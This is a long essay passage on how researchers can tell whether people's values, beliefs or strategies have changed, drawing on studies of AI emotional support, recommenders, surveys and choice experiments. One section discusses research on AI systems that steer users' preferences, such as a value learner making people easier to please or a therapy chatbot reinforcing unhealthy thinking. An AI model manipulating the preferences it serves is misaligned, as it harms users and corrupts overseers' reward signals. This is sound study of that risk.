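### Talking to an AI about one's feelings

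The same ambiguity arises when people turn to chatbots for emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues report two experiments in which people recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner and told them which they had. The pairs exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI (GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

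Afterward, participants said whom they would choose the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of the 529 people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a human stranger. The assigned partner affected this choice both among people who had originally asked for an AI and among those who had asked for a human.

People's beliefs changed too. Before the conversation, they rated on a seven-point scale how heard, understood and supported they expected to feel, and afterward they rated how much they had felt that way. Those who talked to an AI found it 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgmental than they had expected. People who had asked for a human but got an AI ended up rating its support about as high as people who had asked for an AI had expected it to be.

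The human conversations also changed people's beliefs, so the comparison group was not untouched. Participants found the human strangers much less judgmental than they had feared (by 1.23 points), but those who had asked for a human received less support than they had expected (by 0.69 points). Shi and colleagues' counts for each group suggest that most of the gap between the groups arose because five minutes with a kind stranger drew people away from AI, rather than because five minutes with an AI drew them toward it. Among people assigned to an AI, about 68% had asked for one at the start and 70% chose one at the end. Among those assigned to a human, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so these before-and-after figures are only a rough guide.

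Shi and colleagues describe their results as a shift in preferences. This is correct if a preference is just a ranking of options, because people ranked the two partners differently afterward, but it would be misleading as a name for a change in values. A person may want warmth and fear judgment as much as before, and choose differently because she has learned which partner offers more warmth and less judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this doxastic preference change, and the term fits the evidence well. Of the four beliefs the researchers measured, people's expectations of support and judgment were already the strongest predictors of their choice before the conversations, and these are the expectations that changed.

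The evidence doesn't rule out a change in values. One could compare people from the two groups who ended up with the same opinion of both partners, and see whether those who had talked to an AI were still more likely to choose an AI. If they were, something beyond the measured beliefs might be involved, though it could be an unmeasured belief, such as one about how awkward it is to start typing to a machine. The ratings are also imperfect measures of belief, because they record how the last conversation felt rather than what people expect from the next one.

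Shi and colleagues note that participants may have chosen strategically. Someone who asked for a human and got an AI might conclude that the study gives people the opposite of what they request, and ask for an AI next time in the hope of getting a human. The researchers also ran a longer study with OpenAI, partly for this reason and partly because people had made their second choice right after the conversation.

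For 28 days, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would talk to about personal issues and could pick more than one option. Among the 981 people in the final analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

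| Assigned topic | Chose AI at the start | Chose AI after 28 days | Change in share choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Their own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |

The three groups discussed different topics but used the same chatbot for the same month, so familiarity alone can't explain why only two of them shifted toward preferring it. Despite random assignment, the groups started with different levels of AI preference, but the differences between them remained when the researchers adjusted for people's initial answers. Strategic answering is also less plausible, because the survey answers did not determine whom anyone talked to.

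Every group used AI, however, so the study cannot show what would have happened to people who spent the month without a chatbot. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,394 completed the four weeks, and the researchers excluded more for reasons such as missing surveys and using the chatbot too little. If people who disliked the conversations were more likely to quit, the overall rise in AI preference overestimates the rise among everyone who began. The researchers also relied on what people said they would do rather than observing whom they actually turned to.

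The belief ratings came from the shorter experiments, so they don't show why people changed over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT may have discovered that it was better at this than they had thought. They may also have formed a habit, or come to care less about being understood by another person. To test for a lasting change in values, researchers could give everyone an equally good impression of both kinds of partner, make both equally easy to reach, and see whether the groups still chose differently.

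### The listener who never had the app

Some researchers have proposed building the comparison into the value learner, so that it estimates what people would have wanted without it rather than what they want now. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a general version of this idea, counterfactual reward learning, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. Let π₀ be a default policy, such as doing nothing, and let R(h) be the reward function the system would infer from a record h of people's behavior. An ordinary value learner acts on R(h) for the record its own actions helped to produce, while a counterfactual learner acts on its best estimate of R(h) for the record that would have existed under π₀. Its real actions can't alter that hypothetical record, so it gains nothing by making people easier to please.

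Micah Carroll and colleagues applied related reasoning to recommenders in 2022. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) describes their method as estimating from data how recommendations affect people's preferences, then using the estimates to avoid undesirable shifts. This requires a standard for which shifts are undesirable, and one candidate is the natural preference shift, the change people would have gone through without the recommender. If the play rate fell over the year from 73% to 65% in the holdout group and to 50% among the app's users, then 8 points of the users' drop would be natural and the app would have added 15.

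Both approaches infer what people want from their behavior, so they face the same problem they are meant to solve. Suppose the extra 15 points are entirely due to steering. A system that mistook them for a change in taste would try to restore the old taste by playing more folk, even though users were skipping songs to avoid getting too much of it. The estimate also can't be checked for a single person, because a holdout group shows only averages and nobody lives through the same year both with and without the app.

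The choice of default also matters. Lankireddy and colleagues analyze a mathematical model in which users' preferences move toward whatever a recommender suggests, while the recommender treats those preferences as fixed. In the model, people's long-run tastes depend heavily on how much the algorithm experiments with new items instead of repeating what has worked. A player that picks songs at random is an extreme case of experimenting, so it would shape tastes too. A listener in the control group is still exposed to something, whether random songs, the radio or a rival app, and each would lead to a different conclusion about what she would naturally have wanted.

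Even a perfect estimate would not explain why the system should follow it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob wants never to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he wants always to see them, even if he were to stop believing in them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. Most readers will side with the natural Bob, but the numbers in the example don't justify that choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable. If a music app persuades someone who dislikes opera to sit through three of them, and she then loves opera for life, few people would want the app to follow the preferences she had before she heard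 one.

Relying on a person's earlier wishes can also lock them into those wishes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those wishes, it will encourage the patterns even if he would otherwise have questioned them. Natural preference shifts are a better baseline here than a fixed starting point because they include the changes Charlie would have made without the chatbot. But they exclude any improvement that only the chatbot could have produced, and he is presumably using it for that kind of improvement.

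How much authority the unexposed self deserves may depend on which part of the person changed. Carroll and colleagues represent Bob by a "cognitive state" that includes his beliefs and emotions as well as his preferences, so their formal model does not distinguish among them. If Bob has always wanted to know the truth and now believes that conspiracy videos provide it, his two selves share the same values, and the earlier one deserves more authority because he is right about the facts. If Bob knows that the videos are false and has simply come to enjoy them, accuracy doesn't favor either self, and coming first is a much weaker reason to prefer the earlier one.

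## Can counterfactual questions separate beliefs, strategy and values?

A company that wanted to know whether Bob believes the conspiracy videos or only enjoys them could ask him. Economists long distrusted such questions and tried to infer people's preferences from their choices alone. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that this inference fails when people are unsure what their choices will lead to. He recommended asking people to state their expectations as probabilities and analyzing the answers together with their choices.

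One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer who offers too little may end up with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for selfish proposers, who care only about their own payoff, and for fair-minded ones, who care equally about both players' payoffs, under three beliefs about the chance of acceptance. With $10 to split, they would offer:

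| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish | Fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six kinds of proposer offer $5. If a proposer also reports her belief, a researcher can infer her motive from a $5 offer in the top and bottom rows, but not in the middle one. In the middle row, the researcher could ask what she would offer if the other player had to accept. A selfish proposer would offer nothing, and a fair-minded one would still offer half. This is a counterfactual query, which is a question or test choice about what someone would do under stated conditions that differ from the actual ones.

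People's expectations don't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as their answers faithfully describe what they believe. In an American survey from 1994 that Manski describes, people put the chance of a burglary at their home in the coming year at about 16% on average, but only 3% to 5% of a similar sample reported one a year later. An analyst who saw people buying strong locks and assumed they knew the true risk would overestimate how much they dreaded burglary. For choices between two options, such as playing and skipping, *Subjective Expectations* shows that stated expectations and choices together can identify a model of the person's decisions even if the expectations are biased.

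### Two test choices for the folk listener

Suppose the music app offers the folk listener two kinds of test choice. In both, it promises that the recommender will learn nothing from her choice, which sets g to 0. The first is a suggestion with the usual uncertainty, so her log-odds of playing it are m·v. The second is a song that is certain to be good, which also sets m to 1, so her log-odds are v.

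| What changed since spring | Normal use | Ordinary song, no learning | Good song, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Her belief about the suggestions | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Her strategy | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Some of each | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The two test choices together separate all three pure cases, though neither is enough alone. They also work for mixtures such as the last row, where the log-odds are 0 in normal use, 0.4 for the ordinary song and 1.6 for the good one. So v is 1.6, m is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, and g is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which match the numbers used to produce that row.

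If v is zero, the formula for m becomes zero divided by zero, so the app can't tell whether a listener who no longer likes folk has also stopped trusting the suggestions. It can find out by asking her Manski's direct question: what is the percent chance that the next folk suggestion will be good? When v isn't zero, the listener's answer can be used to check the m calculated from the test choices, since the two should match.

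Like the holdout test, this method assumes, among other things, that the wording changes only what it is meant to change, so "good" has to describe the song, not the listener's reaction to it. If the app promised a song she would enjoy, even a listener who had lost her taste for folk would have a reason to play it. But if the app promises only a song that folk fans rate highly, the test can't distinguish someone who no longer enjoys folk from someone who wrongly thinks she no longer does. To tell them apart, the listener would have to hear a few good folk songs and then choose again, but hearing them might revive her taste.

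The test also works only if she chooses as carefully in it as in normal use. If she chose twice as carefully, her log-odds would double, and the strategic listener would play 88% of the ordinary songs instead of 73%. Habit can again look like a change in values. The test measures her values in autumn, so the app needs the same measurements from spring to show that her values changed.

Each choice yields only a yes or a no. Ten choices from one listener would give her play rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, too imprecise to tell 50% from 73%. One choice from each of 100 listeners would reduce the error to 5 points but would average over different people. If half of them had lost their taste and half expected dull covers, they would play 69% of the good songs and 50% of the ordinary ones. A group in which everyone had lost some of their taste and all of their trust in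 the suggestions would play the same percentages.

### Changing beliefs with facts

Researchers can also change people's beliefs by telling them something true. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, did this with New York University students and analyzed the answers of 488 of them. Each student estimated their percent chance of graduating in each of four groups of majors or of dropping out, and what they would expect to earn in each case. The researchers then showed them what Americans with different majors earned, and asked the same questions again a few minutes later.

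Many students had been wrong. On average, they had overestimated the earnings of women with business and economics degrees by 31%. The facts changed what they expected to earn themselves, and Wiswall and Zafar could then see how much their plans changed in response. In simplified form, their model is:

log-odds of a major over humanities = b · (log of expected earnings in that major relative to humanities) + taste

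If the taste stays the same for those few minutes, it cancels when we subtract the earlier answer from the later one, so the change in log-odds depends only on b and the change in expected earnings.

Before seeing the facts, students who expected to earn 1% more in a major, relative to humanities, had about 1.6% higher odds of choosing it. But when the facts raised a student's own expectation by 1%, the odds rose by only 0.15%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Excluding students who changed their expectations by more than $50,000 raised the estimate to 0.275%, which was statistically significant. The estimates probably differ because students expect to earn more in subjects they like, so comparing different students counts part of the effect of taste as an effect of money.

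"Taste" here means everything that stayed fixed for a few minutes, including the difficulty of switching majors late in a degree. Freshmen and sophomores, who can switch more easily, responded nearly twice as strongly as the full sample. Wiswall and Zafar also acknowledge that reading about earnings might lead students to give money more weight. That would be a change in what Dietrich and List call motivational salience, but the calculation would wrongly count it as an effect of beliefs. The study measured students' plans rather than the degrees they completed, but the effect seems to have lasted. In a follow-up survey in early 2012, students' answers were closer to those they gave after seeing the facts than to their original ones.

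A music company could truthfully tell its listeners that half of its current folk suggestions are good. The listener who expected only dull covers would then play 73% of the suggestions. The other two listeners already believe that half are good, so they would keep playing 50%.

A hypothetical choice can sometimes exclude a motive that no fact could remove. Retired people often spend their savings slowly, either because they want to leave an inheritance or because they fear the cost of long-term care. In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2011) asked people to divide an imaginary prize between a fund that could pay only for their care and one that could go only to their heirs. They call this a strategic survey question, where "strategic" describes the researchers' design, not the way people answer. The answers still depend on beliefs, because someone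 who thinks she will never need care may give everything to her heirs, however much she would value good care. In later surveys, members of the group therefore told people to assume they would need care, much as the app guarantees a good song.

### Asking about films before people watch them

MovieLens is a noncommercial website where people rate films and get recommendations. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) used it to measure beliefs before real choices. For each of 1,006 members, they took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the member would like best and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. In each group, they randomly chose one film the site could recommend, one it could ask about but not recommend, and one it would neither recommend nor ask about. When members visited over the next six months, a survey showed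 them ten titles and posters and asked how they expected to rate each film they hadn't seen, and how sure they were.

Members watched about 1.2% of the films in the control condition, 1.4% of those the survey could ask about, and 3.2% of those the site could recommend. These percentages cover only the films that members came across in the experiment and their matched counterparts. Recommending films increased viewing much more than asking about them, but asking also had a small effect. Similarly, a company that asks listeners about folk music may remind some of them to play it.

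People's beliefs about films predicted what they watched. An expected rating one star higher was associated with about a one-percentage-point higher chance of watching, and people were less likely to watch films they were unsure about. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work partly by giving people information. Their revised version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), finds that providing information matters more than bringing films to people's attention, particularly for less experienced consumers.

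But the measured changes in belief were small. On average, recommendation did not significantly change how sure people were or bring their expected ratings closer to the site's predictions. It did both for films they had been very unsure about, but even at the highest level of uncertainty, it moved expectations only about 0.05 stars closer. If a star is worth one percentage point of viewing, that explains about 0.05 of the 1.8 points that recommendation added. The true effect on beliefs was probably larger, because people who were persuaded by a recommendation to watch a film right away gave no second forecast. Members also opened the information pages of recommended films more often, and those who did changed their beliefs more. Still, much of the increase in viewing may have come from something the survey didn't measure, such as seeing a film on the home page repeatedly.

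### Saying and doing

People often act differently in a real situation than they said they would in an imagined one, which economists call hypothetical bias. Manski attributes part of it to incomplete scenarios. If the app asks the listener on Monday morning whether she would play a good folk song, she doesn't know whether she will be tired or in a hurry when it comes on. Her yes may mean only that she would probably play it. A strategic listener has a 73% chance of playing the ordinary song and an 88% chance of playing the good one, so she would answer yes to both. An analyst who treated the share of yes answers as a play rate would get 100% for both songs.

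Manski suggests asking for the percent chance instead, which also provides more information per question. But some people answer "50" when they have no idea, and in the folk example 50% indicates a lost taste. He proposes letting people give a range, so that someone with no idea can answer "0 to 100."

Imagined choices also have no consequences, so a listener may say she would play the folk song because she likes to think of herself as someone who enjoys folk. The app can give her answers consequences by offering her twenty test choices, picking one at random and doing what she chose, either playing the song to the end or moving on. Since she doesn't know which choice will count, she has a reason to treat each one as real. The app must then have a good song ready and keep its promise not to learn from her choice.

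Even sincere people may not know what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 551 forecasts from 277 MovieLens members who rated the film at least a day later. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for models trained for the study on millions of ratings. Members might have rated films to match their forecasts, but this can't be the whole explanation. Forecasts also had a correlation of 0.67 with ratings that some members had given years earlier to films they had since forgotten and reported as unseen.

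This is good evidence that people know something about their own tastes that their past behavior doesn't reveal. But the 551 forecasts were only 2% of those members gave, and they concerned films that people later chose to rate. Members also ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records unanswered prompts as well as answers, so researchers can at least study who responds. Predicting how much one will like a film is also easier than predicting how one will change. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people mispredict how their liking for something will change with repeated exposure, which is the kind of change a recommender is likely to cause.

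A company can check forecasts against later choices. If 200 listeners each report a 70% chance of playing an ordinary song when the recommender isn't learning, about 140 should play one when they get the opportunity. Manski warns that this comparison works only if people's choices don't all depend on the same events. If a famous folk singer died that week, many more might play the song, even though their forecasts were reasonable.

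### When people don't accept the conditions

A listener may understand the app's promises without believing them. Suppose a strategic listener trusts that the song is good but is sure that the recommender will learn from her choice anyway. Her g stays at −1, so she plays 73% of the good songs and 50% of the ordinary ones. Another listener, who expects dull covers, believes that the recommender isn't learning but thinks the promise of a good song has only a 50% chance of being true. She plays the same percentages. If the app assumed that both listeners believed its promises, it would conclude that they had lost half their taste for folk and all their faith in the suggestions, even though neither has lost any of her taste.

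The app could separate the two by asking each listener how likely she thought it was that the song would be good and that the recommender would learn from her choice. Better still, it could make its promises easier to believe by letting her turn learning on or off herself and playing thirty seconds of the song before she chooses.

People may also read more into a question than its author intended. When Manski and a colleague asked students how much they expected to earn with and without a degree, they deliberately gave no reason why a student might end up in either situation. If they had asked students to suppose they chose college, the students might have imagined a future in which college had turned out to suit them. A music app has the same problem if it asks a listener how much she would enjoy a folk song "if you chose to play it," because she will imagine an evening when she is in the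 mood for folk. Asking how much she would enjoy it "if it came on" avoids this.

### Honest answers to a system that learns

A listener who skips folk songs to influence the app has the same reason to answer its questions dishonestly. If she thinks a yes will bring too many folk songs, she may say no to one she would love. Aridor and colleagues assumed that MovieLens members answered honestly because the site sells nothing and better data improve their recommendations. This is plausible for MovieLens, but a site's good intentions aren't enough to ensure honest answers, because the folk listener would try to avoid getting too much folk on a charity's website too.

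In *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions*, the economists Carson and Groves (2007) argue that if people think a survey could affect something they care about, they will give whatever answers they expect to bring about the result they want. Whether those answers are truthful depends on how the question is asked and what the organization will do with the replies. Suppose the app asks how many folk songs a listener wants each week, then averages her answer with its own estimate of nine. If she wants five, she can get them by answering one. If the app instead asks everyone to vote on whether it should stop reacting to single plays, and more yes votes make the change more likely, she has no reason to vote against her own preference.

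For beliefs, researchers can pay people according to a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty the best policy for anyone who wants the highest expected payment. One such rule pays

1 − (p − x)²

where p is the probability she reports, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she really thinks the chance is q, her expected payment is highest when p equals q. The app could use this rule to ask whether the next folk suggestion will be good, but someone else would have to judge the song, since she could otherwise collect the full payment by reporting 0 and calling every song bad. The payment would also have to outweigh anything she hoped to gain by influencing later suggestions.

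Another remedy is to keep the answers away from the recommender. Someone has to see what she chose, so "nothing is recorded" can't be literally true, but a university or an auditor could run the test, keep the individual answers, and give the company only totals. The company would learn how many listeners skip songs to prevent floods, which is enough to justify a gentler update rule.

Carson and Groves's argument suggests that this arrangement also has a problem, because people whose answers affect nothing have little reason to think about them, even though they have no reason to lie. Drawing one of a listener's choices at random and carrying it out solves this problem, provided that the only consequence is whether she hears that song. The company still wouldn't know which listeners to offer more folk. If it asked the auditor for their names and acted on the answers, listeners would soon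 learn that the test was another way to steer the app.

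## Do people's own reports show that their values changed?

Asking people what they want is easier than setting up test choices. Researchers can ask before people start using a system and again months later, then compare the change in their answers with the change in their behavior. Economists call these answers stated preferences, as opposed to the preferences that people's choices suggest.

Suppose the folk listener rates her enjoyment of a good folk song at 8 out of 10 in spring. If she still gives it an 8 in autumn, when her play rate has fallen from 73% to 50%, her taste probably hasn't changed and something else explains the skipping. If she gives it a 5, she probably likes folk less than she did. The question has to be about a good folk song, because a listener who has come to expect dull covers would rate "the folk songs this app suggests" lower even if her taste hadn't changed. Both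 conclusions assume that she isn't answering strategically, that she enjoys what she says she enjoys, and that an 8 means the same thing to her in both seasons.

### The same description, 22 months later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people still endorsed their earlier wishes for AI. In 2023, a group of 1,500 people had described in a few sentences how an AI language model should behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them returned for a new study. Kirk and colleagues showed each person their old description and asked whether it still represented their preferences, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it did.

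Their behavior had changed much more. The share who used AI language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. The steady descriptions don't show whether people also came to value using AI more, because people were describing how an AI should behave, not how much they wanted to use one. Someone can want AI to be honest and polite whether they use it every day or never.

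The 92% is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because people saw their old answer first. Most of us like to be consistent, and it is easier to approve a sensible paragraph than to notice what we would now leave out. To use made-up but plausible numbers, suppose that 95% of people whose wishes had stayed the same would agree with their old description, and so would 80% of people whose wishes had changed. If the two groups were the same size, someone who agreed would have a 54% chance of having stayed the same, and someone who didn't agree would have an 80% chance of having changed. Each of the 42 answers that withheld agreement would then be better evidence about whether that person's wishes had changed than each of the 488 that agreed.

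Kirk and colleagues then invited everyone to edit the description until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 people (47%) did, changing 121 characters on average. Only 42 people had not agreed that the old version still represented their preferences, so at least 206 of the editors revised a description they had just agreed with. Some only tidied the wording, while others added exceptions to a rule or removed it.

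The researchers also used a language model to identify themes in the old and new descriptions. Of 20 groups of themes, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people to 49.8%. This could be a real change, or the experiment may have put personalization in people's minds, since they edited their descriptions right after comparing four AI models over several rounds of conversation and judging how personalized each one felt. And because everyone started from their old text, the comparison would tend to miss wishes that people would have mentioned only if they had written from scratch.

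Two changes to the design would make the result much easier to interpret. Researchers could ask a random half of the participants to write a new description before seeing the old one. They could also ask participants whether a stranger's description represented their preferences. If 85% said it did, 92% agreement with their own descriptions would be weak evidence about whether their values had changed.

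### The same patients, different answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found noticeable instability within two weeks. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add and how much they used to drink. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five planned sessions.

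Each session included 60 comparisons. Six cases appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognize the repeated cases. Depending on the case, an average of 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their most common answer. People were most consistent when nearly all the facts favored the same patient.

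Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then tested how well the models from different sessions agreed about 10,000 new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 153 people who were unstable by both measures provided stronger evidence of drift. For them, a model trained on one session usually predicted later choices less and less well.

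In this least stable group, the total shift in the estimated weights rose steeply from session to session (a correlation of 0.74). This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions and so can never go down. It would rise even if a person's true weights stayed fixed and each session's estimate was off by a random amount.

People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

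These findings are compatible with PRISM-X. People can hold on to a principle while wavering about how to apply it, as one would expect if they construct preferences about particular cases from more lasting values. Participants in PRISM-X could list honesty and kindness without saying which should take priority, whereas every hard kidney case forced a trade-off. For years, someone might want an AI to be both honest and kind, yet change her mind from week to week about whether it should tell her friend that his novel is dull.

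People can also waver without any change in values. Under the Boltzmann formula, a person whose log-odds of choosing patient A are fixed at 2.2 picks A 90% of the time. Any two of her answers will then differ 18% of the time, however far apart she gives them. Each repeated case in the kidney data appeared twice per session, so we can compare disagreement within sessions to disagreement between them. If a person's answers disagreed 18% of the time within a session but 30% between the first session and the last, the extra 12 points would suggest that something had changed in between.

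PRISM-X offers a similar measure of how inconsistent people's answers are within a single sitting. Participants rated their conversations with four AI models from 0 to 100 and also ranked the models. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time. We need to know how often answers differ even when values haven't changed before we treat a different answer as a changed value.

### How ratings change when liking does not

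Random errors in ratings don't always cancel out. Suppose a listener rates two songs at 5 out of 10. Her ratings are rough, and her true liking for each song is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She then chooses the song she likes better, or either one if she likes them equally. Later she rates both again, this time accurately.

| True liking of song A | True liking of song B | New rating of the chosen song | New rating of the rejected song |
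|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average: 5 | Average: 5 | Average: 5.5 | Average: 4.5 |

On average, the chosen song's rating has risen from 5 to 5.5 and the rejected song's has fallen from 5 to 4.5. Her liking never changed, although it looks as if choosing a song made her like it more. Her choice reflected a difference in liking that her first ratings didn't show.

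Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, raised this objection to half a century of psychology experiments. In these "free-choice" experiments, people rated or ranked a set of items, chose between two of them, and then rated or ranked the whole set again. The chosen item usually rose and the rejected one fell, which psychologists took as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

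Chen and Risen tested their objection by having 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of them made the choice before the second ranking, as in the usual experiment, and their two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in favor of the chosen one. The other half chose after the second ranking, so the choice couldn't have affected how they ranked the prints, but their prints still moved apart by 1.75 places in favor of the one they later chose. The difference between the groups was not significant.

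In a second experiment, 100 people expected to receive the print they chose, which raised the stakes. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among people who chose between the rankings and by 0.94 among those who chose afterward. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but choosing may have had some effect of its own.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they study only choices. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence that rejecting it made them like it less. If a child already preferred the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B), there are three possible rankings that include the third sticker (C): ABC,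 ACB and CAB. B beats C in just one of them, so we should expect children to pick B about a third of the time even if their tastes never change.

Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that imperfect ratings make chosen and rejected items move apart. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the general claim is false, because some patterns of error can move the items closer together. They prove that it holds when both items get the same first rating, as in the example of the two songs. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people whose true preferences never changed. The false effect was clear for items with the same first rating and barely noticeable for items with very different ones. But the theory that people justify their choices predicts the same pattern, since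 close choices need more justifying.

When later researchers corrected the design, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that unpublished failures explained it. But the effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered experiment that used paid choices between lotteries and found no support for the effect.

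Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, suggest that a hard choice makes people consider things they had ignored, so their ratings can really change without their justifying the choice. Someone might rate a chocolate bar and an orange equally for taste, then choose the orange after thinking about health, and still have health in mind when she rates them again. Her beliefs have changed if she has just remembered that oranges are healthier, but if she knew it all along and has come to care about it more, her values have changed, at least temporarily.

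A company could make the same mistake with its surveys. Suppose a group of new listeners all rate folk at 5, although half of them actually like it at 4 and half at 6. Over the next year, those at 6 play a lot of folk and those at 4 play little. If the company then surveys them more carefully and sorts them by how much folk they play, the average rating will be 6 among the heavy players and 4 among the rest. Both the ratings and the listening will make it look as if a year with the app drove people's tastes apart, though nobody's taste changed. The company can avoid this by comparing groups it formed at random, such as the app's users and a holdout group, because both should contain the same mix of people who first rated folk too high or too low. It can also ask each person several times before launch and average the answers.

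### When the question comes to mean something else

A person's answers can also change because she reads the question or the scale differently. Health researchers call this response shift. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) say it occurs whenever a change in what researchers are trying to measure doesn't fully explain the change in people's answers. They trace the term to a 1979 study of a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterward, yet said in interviews that the program had helped them. The researchers suspected that participants had changed their standard for what counted as dogmatic.

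Vanier and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. In recalibration, the person's standard changes. Someone who rates her back pain at 5 out of 10 might rate the same pain at 3 after she has had a kidney stone and learned what a 10 feels like. In reprioritization, some parts of what she is rating come to matter more than others. For example, friendships may become more important to her quality of life after a crash leaves her with a permanent disability. In reconceptualization, her understanding of what she is rating changes. After an episode of depression, for example, she may count exhaustion as part of her mental health.

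All three complicate the measurement of change for health researchers. But anyone testing whether values have changed should look for reprioritization, because it is a change in how much the parts matter to a person. Recalibration is the main threat to that test. A listener who has spent a year with excellent folk songs may lower her rating of a decent one from 8 to 6 while enjoying it as much as ever. Comparing her with a holdout group doesn't solve this problem if the app itself raised her standards.

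Reconceptualization can hide a change as well as create one. Someone who asked for a "personalized" AI in 2023 might have meant one that used her name. By 2025, she might have meant one that remembered their past conversations. She could truthfully say that she still wanted a "personalized" AI, although she now wanted something quite different.

One way to detect recalibration is to ask people to rate the past again, which researchers call a then-test. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain at 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterward. Looking back, he thought the first rating should have been 6. By his current standard, his pain had fallen by 1 point instead of 3, and recalibration accounts for the other 2. But a then-test relies on memory, and Vanier and colleagues explain that people often reconstruct the past from how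 they feel now and how much they expect to have changed. A listener who believes that apps ruin people's taste may remember loving folk music more than she did.

Another way is to ask several questions about the same thing and test whether they stay related to it in the same way, a property called measurement invariance. A simple model of a person's answers is:

answer to question i = a_i + b_i · L + error

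Here L is how much she likes folk, a_i is the starting level for question i, and b_i is how strongly the answer depends on L. Researchers test whether the a's and b's are the same in both surveys. In the most common version of the test, they treat a change in a_i as recalibration, a change in b_i as reprioritization, and a b_i that becomes zero, or stops being zero, as reconceptualization.

Suppose a company asks how much people enjoy folk music, how much they would miss it, and how much of it the app should play. If their liking falls by 2 points, all three answers should fall, and the answer to question i should fall by 2·b_i. If only the answer about the app falls, a loss of liking can't explain it, and the company should suspect that people are adapting strategically because they fear getting too much folk.

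But the test can't detect a shift in every a_i that is proportional to b_i. If every a_i fell by 2·b_i, the answers would be the same as if liking had fallen by 2 points. The analyst therefore has to assume that some of the questions kept their meaning. More data from the same questions won't resolve this ambiguity, which is the same kind that reward shaping leaves in behavior.

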